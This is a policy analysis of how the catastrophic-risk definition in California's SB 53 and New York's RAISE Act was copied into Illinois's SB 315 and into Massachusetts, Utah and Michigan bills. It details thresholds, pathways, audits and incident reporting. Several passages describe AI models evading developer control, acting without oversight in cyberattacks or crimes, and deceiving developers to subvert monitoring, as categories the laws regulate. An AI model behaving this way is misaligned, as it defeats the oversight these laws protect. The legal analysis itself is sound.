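# How California's and New York's definition of catastrophic AI risk has spread to other state and federal bills

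## The definition California and New York share

California and New York were the first states to enact laws aimed specifically at the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. The legislature rewrote that act in early 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws address "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same words. The term means, roughly, the risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three listed ways. Illinois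 has since adopted the definition almost unchanged, and federal bills contain reworked versions of it.

The two laws mostly require disclosure. The largest developers must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. Every developer the laws cover must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and the largest must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the California bill. The description fits New York's act too. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, finds that the two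 laws' scope and core requirements are largely identical.

### Which models and which developers

Both laws define their scope through a few nested terms. A foundation model is an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, has a general-purpose design and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer can bring an existing model above the threshold by training it further.

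A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and the Assembly committee lists the increase among several changes that responded to the bill's opponents.

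### The definition, clause by clause

California's definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in AGORA's archive copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is in section 1420 of the General Business Law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The two texts are the same except for numbering, punctuation and whether figures are spelled out.

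The definition covers "a foreseeable and material risk" of harm, so it can apply to a model that has hurt no one, including one still in testing. It excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated and, presumably, remote or trivial chances of harm. But neither statute defines "foreseeable" or "material" or attaches a probability to either term. Two developers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths is material.

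The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Use includes a company's own work with the model before any customer has access. Storage would include, for instance, keeping the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) on a poorly secured server, where a thief could copy them. One of these activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker requirement than causing it. If a terrorist used a company's model to learn how to make a pathogen and then released it, the company may have materially contributed to the resulting deaths, even though the terrorist is the obvious cause.

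The next element is the severity threshold, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people". On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and forty-one serious injuries would suffice, although neither statute explains what makes an injury serious. The second is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, whether tangible or intangible. A separate section of each law excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in the market value of the developer or a victim company does not count, however large. The two kinds of harm cannot be combined to reach the threshold, so an incident that injured forty people and caused $900 million in damage would not qualify.

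The harm must arise "from a single incident", so fifty-one deaths in fifty-one unrelated events do not qualify, however similar the events. The Assembly committee applied this phrase to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. The phrase could be read as applying only to property damage, since it directly follows the words about property, but the committee's reading makes better sense because the list of pathways is attached to the same phrase and would otherwise be limited to property damage too. "Incident" is not defined, so a hacking campaign that runs for months may or may not count as one.

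Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model behaving in at least one of three ways, the pathways.

The weapons pathway covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It applies even if a human is in charge throughout and the model only advises. It does not cover help with guns or conventional explosives, however many people they might kill.

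The autonomy pathway has two conditions of its own. The model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The comparison with a human means a court doesn't have to decide whether software can commit a crime. If a criminal steers a model step by step through a cyberattack on a power grid, he is supervising it, so the attack falls outside this pathway.

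The control pathway covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, even if no weapon or crime is involved. Its wording is the shortest of the three pathways, but it may be the broadest because neither law defines control or evasion.

The Assembly committee presented the three pathways as an application of advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group Newsom convened after he vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. According to the committee, each pathway represents a capability that used to require expert knowledge. In its example, a search engine can point someone to material on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the material and guide the person through manufacture.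 This explanation fits the weapons pathway well and cyberattacks reasonably well. It fits the control pathway less well, because a model escaping supervision is not a task that laypeople once needed an expert to do. For that pathway, the committee argued instead that models able to operate with little or no human prompting can evade control in ways earlier technologies could not.

The same reasoning explains the most important of the three exclusions, which covers risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The risk from a model's answer is therefore excluded if a textbook or website provides substantially similar information, but not if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot, which also runs on a foundation model. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The remaining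 one covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little because the main clause already requires a material contribution.

The definition requires all of these elements: a foreseeable and material risk, a material contribution by the developer's activity, one of the two severity thresholds, a single incident and one of the three pathways, with no exclusion applying. Summaries often lose this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison lists the severity threshold and the three pathways as four alternatives. On that reading, any expert-level help with a chemical weapon would be a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon could injure only a handful of people. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* presents the pathways correctly. Both comparisons misstate the casualty number,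 as "50 or more" and "50+" respectively, but a difference of one person will rarely matter. The Assembly committee's own synopsis makes the definition too narrow by mentioning deaths but not serious injuries.

### What depends on the definition

Most of the safety duties in these laws use the definition of catastrophic risk. The "frontier AI framework" that a large frontier developer must publish consists, by definition, of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the dangers of internal use. A framework about bias and privacy alone would not comply, but one that omitted election disinformation could, because disinformation is not one of the definition's pathways. The laws set which risks developers must look for, but each developer chooses the capability thresholds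 at which it will treat a model as able to pose a catastrophic risk.

The definition also determines which risk assessments developers must report. When a large frontier developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer specifies the alternative schedule in California, but the state's office must agree to it in New York. Both laws also forbid frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

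Incident reporting depends on the definition only in part. Both laws define a "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, as any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
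- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two kinds of incident that developers must report, harm from a materialized catastrophic risk and deception by a model, are tied to the definition of catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model are not, and a single injury is enough to make them reportable, so a developer may have to report an event with far fewer than 50 casualties. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority,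 such as the police.

California also uses the term in its protections for employees, which New York's act lacks. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if the employee is responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 puts a second copy of the definition in the Labor Code for these protections, replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout. The protections therefore also cover reports about a frontier developer's smaller models, to which the publication duties do not apply.

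Both laws penalize only large frontier developers, for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither law forbids a developer to build or release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and neither makes it pay for a catastrophe. Both leave other legal duties in place, so people injured in a catastrophe would have to rely on the claims existing law gives them.

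The definition does place some indirect limits on large developers, because they must follow their own frameworks. A developer that has published a promise not to release models above a certain capability threshold violates the statute if it releases one anyway. But the company sets this restriction itself and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Where the wording came from

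The shared definition developed from an older term, "critical harm". That term appears in both the bill that Newsom vetoed (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

| Law | Defined term | Casualties | Damage | Pathways |
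|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime-like conduct with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapon; crime-like conduct with no meaningful human intervention |
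| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |

The term changed along with the purpose of the bills. California's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from making a model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban on deployment. Such a ban has to describe the harm that developers must not bring about. SB 53 sets out what developers must assess and disclose, which only requires describing a risk.

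New York's legislature replaced the state's definition with California's by repealing its existing article and enacting a new one. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026), a trade group's legislative bulletin, lists the new law as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) dates Hochul's signature to March 27.

The replacement is wider than New York's earlier text in some places and narrower in others. It cuts the casualty threshold by about half. It also lists evading control as a pathway to harm, whereas the June 2025 bill mentioned it only as something a developer's testing procedure should look for. When a person inflicts harm with a model's help, a material contribution to the harm is now enough. The earlier text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's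 conduct be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or mitigated the harm.

In other respects, the earlier text was broader. It had no single-incident condition and no exclusion for public information, and it covered any crime under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That included arson, which is not among the four crimes named in the new definition. SB 1047 had been broader still, with a catch-all for other grave harms and an express mention of a "series of cyberattacks".

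The two acts that now share this definition differ slightly. New York's applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to share the cost of administering the law.

The acts also differ in how their wording might change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for "catastrophic risk". New York's office may recommend updates to any part of the act. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar threshold each year with inflation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such clause, so their $1 billion threshold will fall in real terms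 as prices rise, unless the legislatures amend it.

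## Illinois: adoption almost word for word

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators copied the definition of catastrophic risk that California and New York share without changing its substance. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. From 2028, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, which neither California nor New York requires.

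### The two texts side by side

The definition is in section 5 of the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same severity threshold, pathways and exclusions as SB 53. The definition differs from the California text in AGORA's archive only in format, while the terms that support it differ slightly more.

| Passage | California | Illinois |
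|---|---|---|
| Dollar threshold | "one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)" | "$1,000,000,000" |
| Pathways | Lettered (A) to (C), ending in full stops | Numbered (1) to (3), separated by semicolons |
| Exclusions | In a numbered paragraph, lettered (A) to (C) | In an unnumbered paragraph, numbered (1) to (3) |
| "Deploy" leaves out access given mainly for | "developing or evaluating" the model | "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model |
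| "Frontier developer" | Someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power | Someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power |
| "Artificial intelligence" | The act defines "artificial intelligence model" itself | The act borrows a definition of AI from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act |
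| "Person" | No definition in the act | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, as in New York |
| Catastrophic risk in the whistleblower rules | A second definition, covering all foundation models | The same definition as in the rest of the act |

Because Illinois adds the word "researching", giving a model to a university laboratory that mainly wants to study it does not count as "deploying" it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. In California, the developer would have to argue that the study counts as evaluation. The addition hardly narrows the definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers a company's development, storage and use of a model.

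Illinois's reason for rewording the definition of "frontier developer" is less clear. SB 53 expressly covers a company that has begun a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not yet done so. Illinois dropped the reference to intention, although a company that "initiates" such a run probably still qualifies.

Illinois's whistleblower rules are narrower than California's because they protect a report of catastrophic risk only if the risk comes from a frontier model, not from one of the developer's smaller models.

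Illinois also copied the definition's gaps, including its undefined terms and lack of an inflation adjustment. The same wording could mean different things in different states, because the autonomy pathway depends on what counts as murder, assault, extortion or theft, and each state defines those crimes in its own law.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. That is correct, but the firm's paraphrase adds fraud to the list of crimes. The statute mentions just theft by false pretense, which covers only some kinds of fraud.

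### How the bill passed

When senators introduced SB 315 in January 2025, it made only technical changes to the short title of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. The bill had sat idle for about a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment on May 11, 2026, that replaced its entire text.

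She could draw on other Illinois bills as well as the California and New York laws. Her own earlier *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* followed California's SB 53 closely and included "ILCompute", a counterpart to the public computing cluster planned in that law. SB 315 left the cluster out. Representative Daniel Didech, who became SB 315's House sponsor, had proposed third-party audits of large frontier developers in his *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also dealt with chatbots.

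The bill then moved quickly, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its backers announced it on May 13, and the Senate's Executive Committee endorsed the new text 13–0 the same day. The full Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, a day before SB3444, a rival bill on liability for "critical harms", went back to committee. The House passed SB 315 by 110–0 on May 27. Didech filed a motion to reconsider that vote and withdrew it two days later, which cleared the bill for the governor. At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

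OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, according to Shaw Local, an Illinois newspaper group. OpenAI argued for a national standard limited to the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that seeks AI regulation, addressed the weapons pathway. He testified that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

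The bill's critics included Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, and Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade association. Senate Republican leader John Curran questioned the bill in committee but later co-sponsored it. Much of the criticism concerned the audits. Kudon also argued that the definition of "frontier model" might eventually cover more companies than legislators intended. Shaw Local quoted nobody who objected to the definition of catastrophic risk.

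### A borrowed definition with a heavier duty

After Pritzker signed the law, its supporters and its former critics described it differently. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents it as modeled after the laws of California and New York. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* calls it "the first of its kind in the country". Both descriptions are partly true, because a state can copy the definition of catastrophic risk and write the rest of the law itself. The definition only determines which dangers the law covers, while other clauses determine what a company must do about them, who checks, and what happens if the company fails.

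Illinois also took much of the rest from its predecessors. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ownership statements, the administrative fees and the scale of penalties follow New York, and the whistleblower rules follow California. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, as California's SB 53 does in nearly the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists this requirement among the ways in which Illinois went beyond California. Illinois does make a small addition by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

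The audit requirement is Illinois's large addition. California and New York rely on published frameworks and reports, in which a large developer must disclose its use of outside evaluators. Neither state requires a developer to hire any, so one that used none could apparently comply by saying so. In those states, nobody outside the company has to compare its conduct with its framework unless the attorney general investigates. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois requirement.

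The Illinois audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and false statements. Section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did.

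The borrowed term "catastrophic risk" limits what the auditor checks, because a framework consists of protocols for managing such risks. If a developer's framework covered biological weapons and cyberattacks but not models that evade control, an auditor could report the omission as a departure from the act. But the auditor would have no reason to mention it if the same company's chatbot encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. The act also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible, so a developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it should pass.

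The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the quality of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

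A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty itself but could lead to one, because failing to follow a framework is a separate violation and the attorney general receives the redacted report.

The bill's progress through the Senate shows that legislators treated the definition separately from the audit duty. The first AI text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), already contained the definition of catastrophic risk exactly as Pritzker later signed it. Its audit clause was much less detailed than the signed version. It would have started in 2027 and required only that auditors follow "best practices", with no test of competence or independence. Curran remarked that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as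 an auditor.

The later amendments supplied the missing qualifications and delayed the start by a year. They drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The enacted version gives the state less access to the auditor's findings than the May 11 version, which let developers withhold parts of the report from state officials only where federal law required it. The enacted version also lets developers redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

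In California, by contrast, an analysis by the State Assembly shows that a draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, but the enacted law does not require them. New York made a smaller change to the duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. The three states therefore attach different duties to the same definition.

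### Whether the audits break the common standard

Kudon objected that Illinois had departed from a plan to have "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier AI legislation. He and other critics feared that such changes would undermine the national standard that companies wanted. Edly-Allen replied that the audits were meant to ensure that developers complied with the same requirements the other states impose.

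The text largely supports her. The audit clause adds no new category of risk or safety test, and a company can still write one framework for all three states. But Kudon is right that the states no longer impose the same burden. The audit costs money, gives an outsider access to internal records and produces a public document that the other two laws do not require. The states still have a common standard in the sense of a shared definition and a shared framework, but complying with California's law is no longer enough to comply with Illinois's.

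His complaint about cost is weaker. He called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but the requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon answered that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that smaller companies could become frontier developers by adapting other companies' models. Even then, they would not need an audit until their revenue exceeded $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies Shaw Local expected the bill to cover, supported it with the audits included.

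Linero of TechNet raised a more practical objection, telling the committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications. The requirement that auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards only partly addresses this, since they must still judge whether a developer "substantially" complied with a law whose definition of catastrophic risk uses "material" and "foreseeable" without defining them. California's drafters also worried about the supply of auditors, and the audit clause they abandoned would not have applied until 2030, to give the industry time to grow. The Illinois audit requirement applies two years earlier than that.

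Unlike the trade groups, Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, considered the bill's requirements modest for the technology involved, though he welcomed the bill. He warned that such baseline standards could become locked in as the long-term norm.

Illinois also accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they require independent audits. All three states let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, the federal standard can replace only the state's incident-reporting rules, and it must have comparable reporting requirements and aim to address catastrophic risk. In Illinois, it can replace the whole act, but only if it addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and its audit requirements are at least as strict as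 the state's. A federal law that copied the definition and duties in New York's act, including its 72-hour reporting deadline, could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

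## Other state bills that kept, changed or dropped the definition

Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah have proposed frontier AI bills built around a threshold for mass harm, but none of the bills has become law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), known as S. 2630, copied California's definition. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, copied the definition and edited it. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) used an older, related definition.

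| | Michigan HB 4668 | Massachusetts S. 2630 | Utah HB 286, first substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | June 24, 2025 | October 8, 2025 | January 28, 2026 |
| Defined term | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, with "catastrophic loss" as a separate term |
| Casualties | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
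| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single-incident condition | "Through an incident" of a listed kind | "Arising from a single incident" | "In a single incident" |
| Weapons | Creation and release of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only without meaningful human oversight | Only without meaningful human oversight |
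| Other crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Not a pathway | Pathway | Pathway |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | At least $5 million of computing on one model and $100 million in total within 12 months | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million |
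| Latest status | House committee (March 2026) | AI chapter passed the Senate in a larger bill, in conference (November 2026) | Failed in the 2026 session |

Two of the three bills keep both the 50-person and the $1 billion thresholds, while Michigan's keeps only the $1 billion threshold. The enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois have both, so all six texts include the $1 billion threshold and five also include the 50-person one.

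A count based on summaries of the bills would be different, because some summaries misstate the thresholds. Gander Newsroom (2025) and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025) both give Michigan's damage threshold as $100 million, but the bill sets it at $1 billion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the American thresholds as "more than 50–100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damages". That leaves out serious injuries and implies that both thresholds must be met, when either is enough.

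### Copying or common descent

A bill may resemble SB 53 because it is based on SB 53, or because both are based on SB 1047, an earlier bill that also defined mass harm from AI. A bill based on SB 1047 would look much like SB 53 even if SB 53 had never passed, so it would not show that California's current definition had spread.

Dates help to separate the two cases. A bill filed before Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, cannot have copied the law as enacted, but it could have copied a draft. SB 53 had existed in some form since January 7, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amended versions from February 27 and March 27.

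The wording therefore has to be compared too, particularly phrases that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently. "Chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" is a stock phrase, so its presence in two bills is weak evidence of copying. Phrases that changed as SB 53 was revised are better evidence. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, one 2025 draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A California State Assembly analysis of the July draft shows the same number and a damage clause about "rights in money or property". By September, legislators had cut the number to 50, removed "scheme, or course of conduct" and rewritten the damage clause as "damage to, or loss of, property". A bill with the later phrases probably derives from the enacted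 law, while a bill with the discarded ones must have another source.

The Massachusetts bill copies California's definition word for word, including the dollar figure in both words and numerals. Its text dates from nine days after Newsom signed California's act. It has the same name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and changes the name of California's public computing cluster from CalCompute to "MassCompute". It also calls parts of a section "subdivisions", as California does. Halfway through section 2, the lettering starts again at (a), where California's act begins a new section.

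The first version of the Massachusetts bill was closer to California's SB 1047. Senator Barry Finegold filed that version, S. 37, in January 2025. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary, it would have required the highest-risk models to have a kill switch that could shut down the whole system and its offshoots. CSIS traces that idea to SB 1047 and notes that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all lack it. A legislative committee then replaced S. 37 with S. 2630 but kept its title, so a bill's title and sponsor are poor evidence of where its definition came from.

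Utah's text is also a copy, though a less literal one. It has the 50-person threshold, the three pathways in California's order and the three exclusions in nearly the same words. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match those in New York's amended act instead. That act became law two months after the Utah text, so if Utah borrowed the penalties, they must have come from a proposal.

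The source of Michigan's bill is harder to trace. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it three months before SB 53 became law. It has two of the three discarded wordings, "more than 100 people" and "rights in money or property", but not "scheme, or course of conduct". Its opening also nearly matches the July draft of SB 53. Both refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" from a large developer's "development, storage" and "deployment" of a foundation model. But the July draft came after Michigan's bill, so Lightner's drafters must have used an earlier draft of SB 53 or a text that both bills drew on.

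Some of Michigan's other phrases resemble those in earlier bills. Its clause on criminal conduct requires "limited human intervention", which is close to SB 1047's "limited human oversight". New York's bill of June 2025 required that there be no meaningful human intervention. Michigan's duties closely resemble those in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), a bill from early that year. Both bills require developers to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol, to report every 90 days and to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" each year. Both also define employees to include unpaid advisors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk.

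That text, on the Illinois General Assembly's site, refers to "critical harm" from "covered models", as SB 1047 did. Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, filed a complete rewrite of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025). The bill stalled shortly afterwards, in April 2025. Michigan's drafters may have worked from a version of the Illinois bill, an early version of SB 53, or both.

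Michigan's bill and SB 53 fairly clearly draw on the same earlier texts, though it is uncertain which text Michigan's bill was directly based on. Michigan's bill is not a copy of SB 53, so its 100-person threshold does not show that the state considered California's threshold of 50 and chose a higher one. Its $1 billion figure is not independent support for California's either, because both bills probably took the figure from a common source.

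### Michigan's older wording

Michigan's definition covers fewer incidents than California's in some respects and more in others. An attack that killed 60 people would be large enough to meet California's definition but not Michigan's. Michigan also doesn't list a model evading control as a pathway, although a developer's testing procedures would have to account for the possibility. Its weapons pathway requires the "creation and release" of a weapon, while California's covers help with either creation or release.

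Michigan's definition is much broader on cyberattacks. It counts any attack "conducted by or assisted by" a foundation model, whether or not a human directs it, so it could include an attack that a criminal steers step by step, which California's autonomy pathway leaves out. Where a person inflicts the harm, the developer's activities must have made it "substantially easier or more likely". Michigan also covers crimes such as arson that California's list omits, and it has no exclusion for publicly accessible information. The "substantially easier" condition would rule out some of the same cases, since a model that repeats information from a library book hardly makes an attack easier.

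The Michigan bill identifies large developers by what they spend. To qualify, a company would need to have developed a model using at least $5 million worth of computing power and, within the previous 12 months, one or more models using at least $100 million worth in total. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Lansing news service MIRS, presents the two thresholds as alternatives, which would bring in many more companies. A startup with a large training budget and no revenue would have full duties in Michigan but avoid the heaviest duties in California. A profitable company that cheaply adapted someone else's model would have no duties in Michigan.

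In Michigan, the definition would help decide what a company must assess and publish, and also when a court could intervene in its work, which the definition does not do in California, New York or Illinois. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction if a large developer's activities "present an imminent critical risk". This makes the vagueness of "foreseeable and material" more serious, because misjudging those words could not only weaken a company's safety framework but also lead a judge to halt a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

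At a committee hearing that MIRS covered, one witness warned that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control". The bill's definition covers such behavior only if it takes the form of a crime, a cyberattack or a weapon. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, opposed the bill. It predicted that the required audits, risk assessments and published protocols, together with a companion bill on criminal uses of AI, would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. But the bill would cover developers wherever they are based, so a company might not escape it by moving.

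The bill was in a House committee as of March 19, 2026, the date of the latest entry in LegiList's bill tracker, *HB 4668* (2025). CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, described the bill as "not close to final approval". It will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when Michigan's two-year session ends.

### Massachusetts: the same definition, with outside evaluators

S. 2630 would have added little to California's law beyond enforcement in another state. That state's attorney general would have received the incident reports and summaries of internal risk that, under California's law, go to the Office of Emergency Services. The bill left the use of outside evaluators voluntary.

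In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee put a chapter with the same number, 93M, into a large economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). According to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, this version still only required safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether to require audits. A week later, during the floor debate, Senator Rush offered an amendment that replaced this approach with three new duties (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026).

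Large frontier developers would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. For each type of catastrophic risk, the report would describe what the company's models can do, how that could lead to harm and how much risk remains after safeguards. It would have to contain enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". The definition doesn't include a standard for what makes a risk "material", and the reports would partly make up for this. A company could still set its own standard, but readers could see how it had applied that standard to its models.

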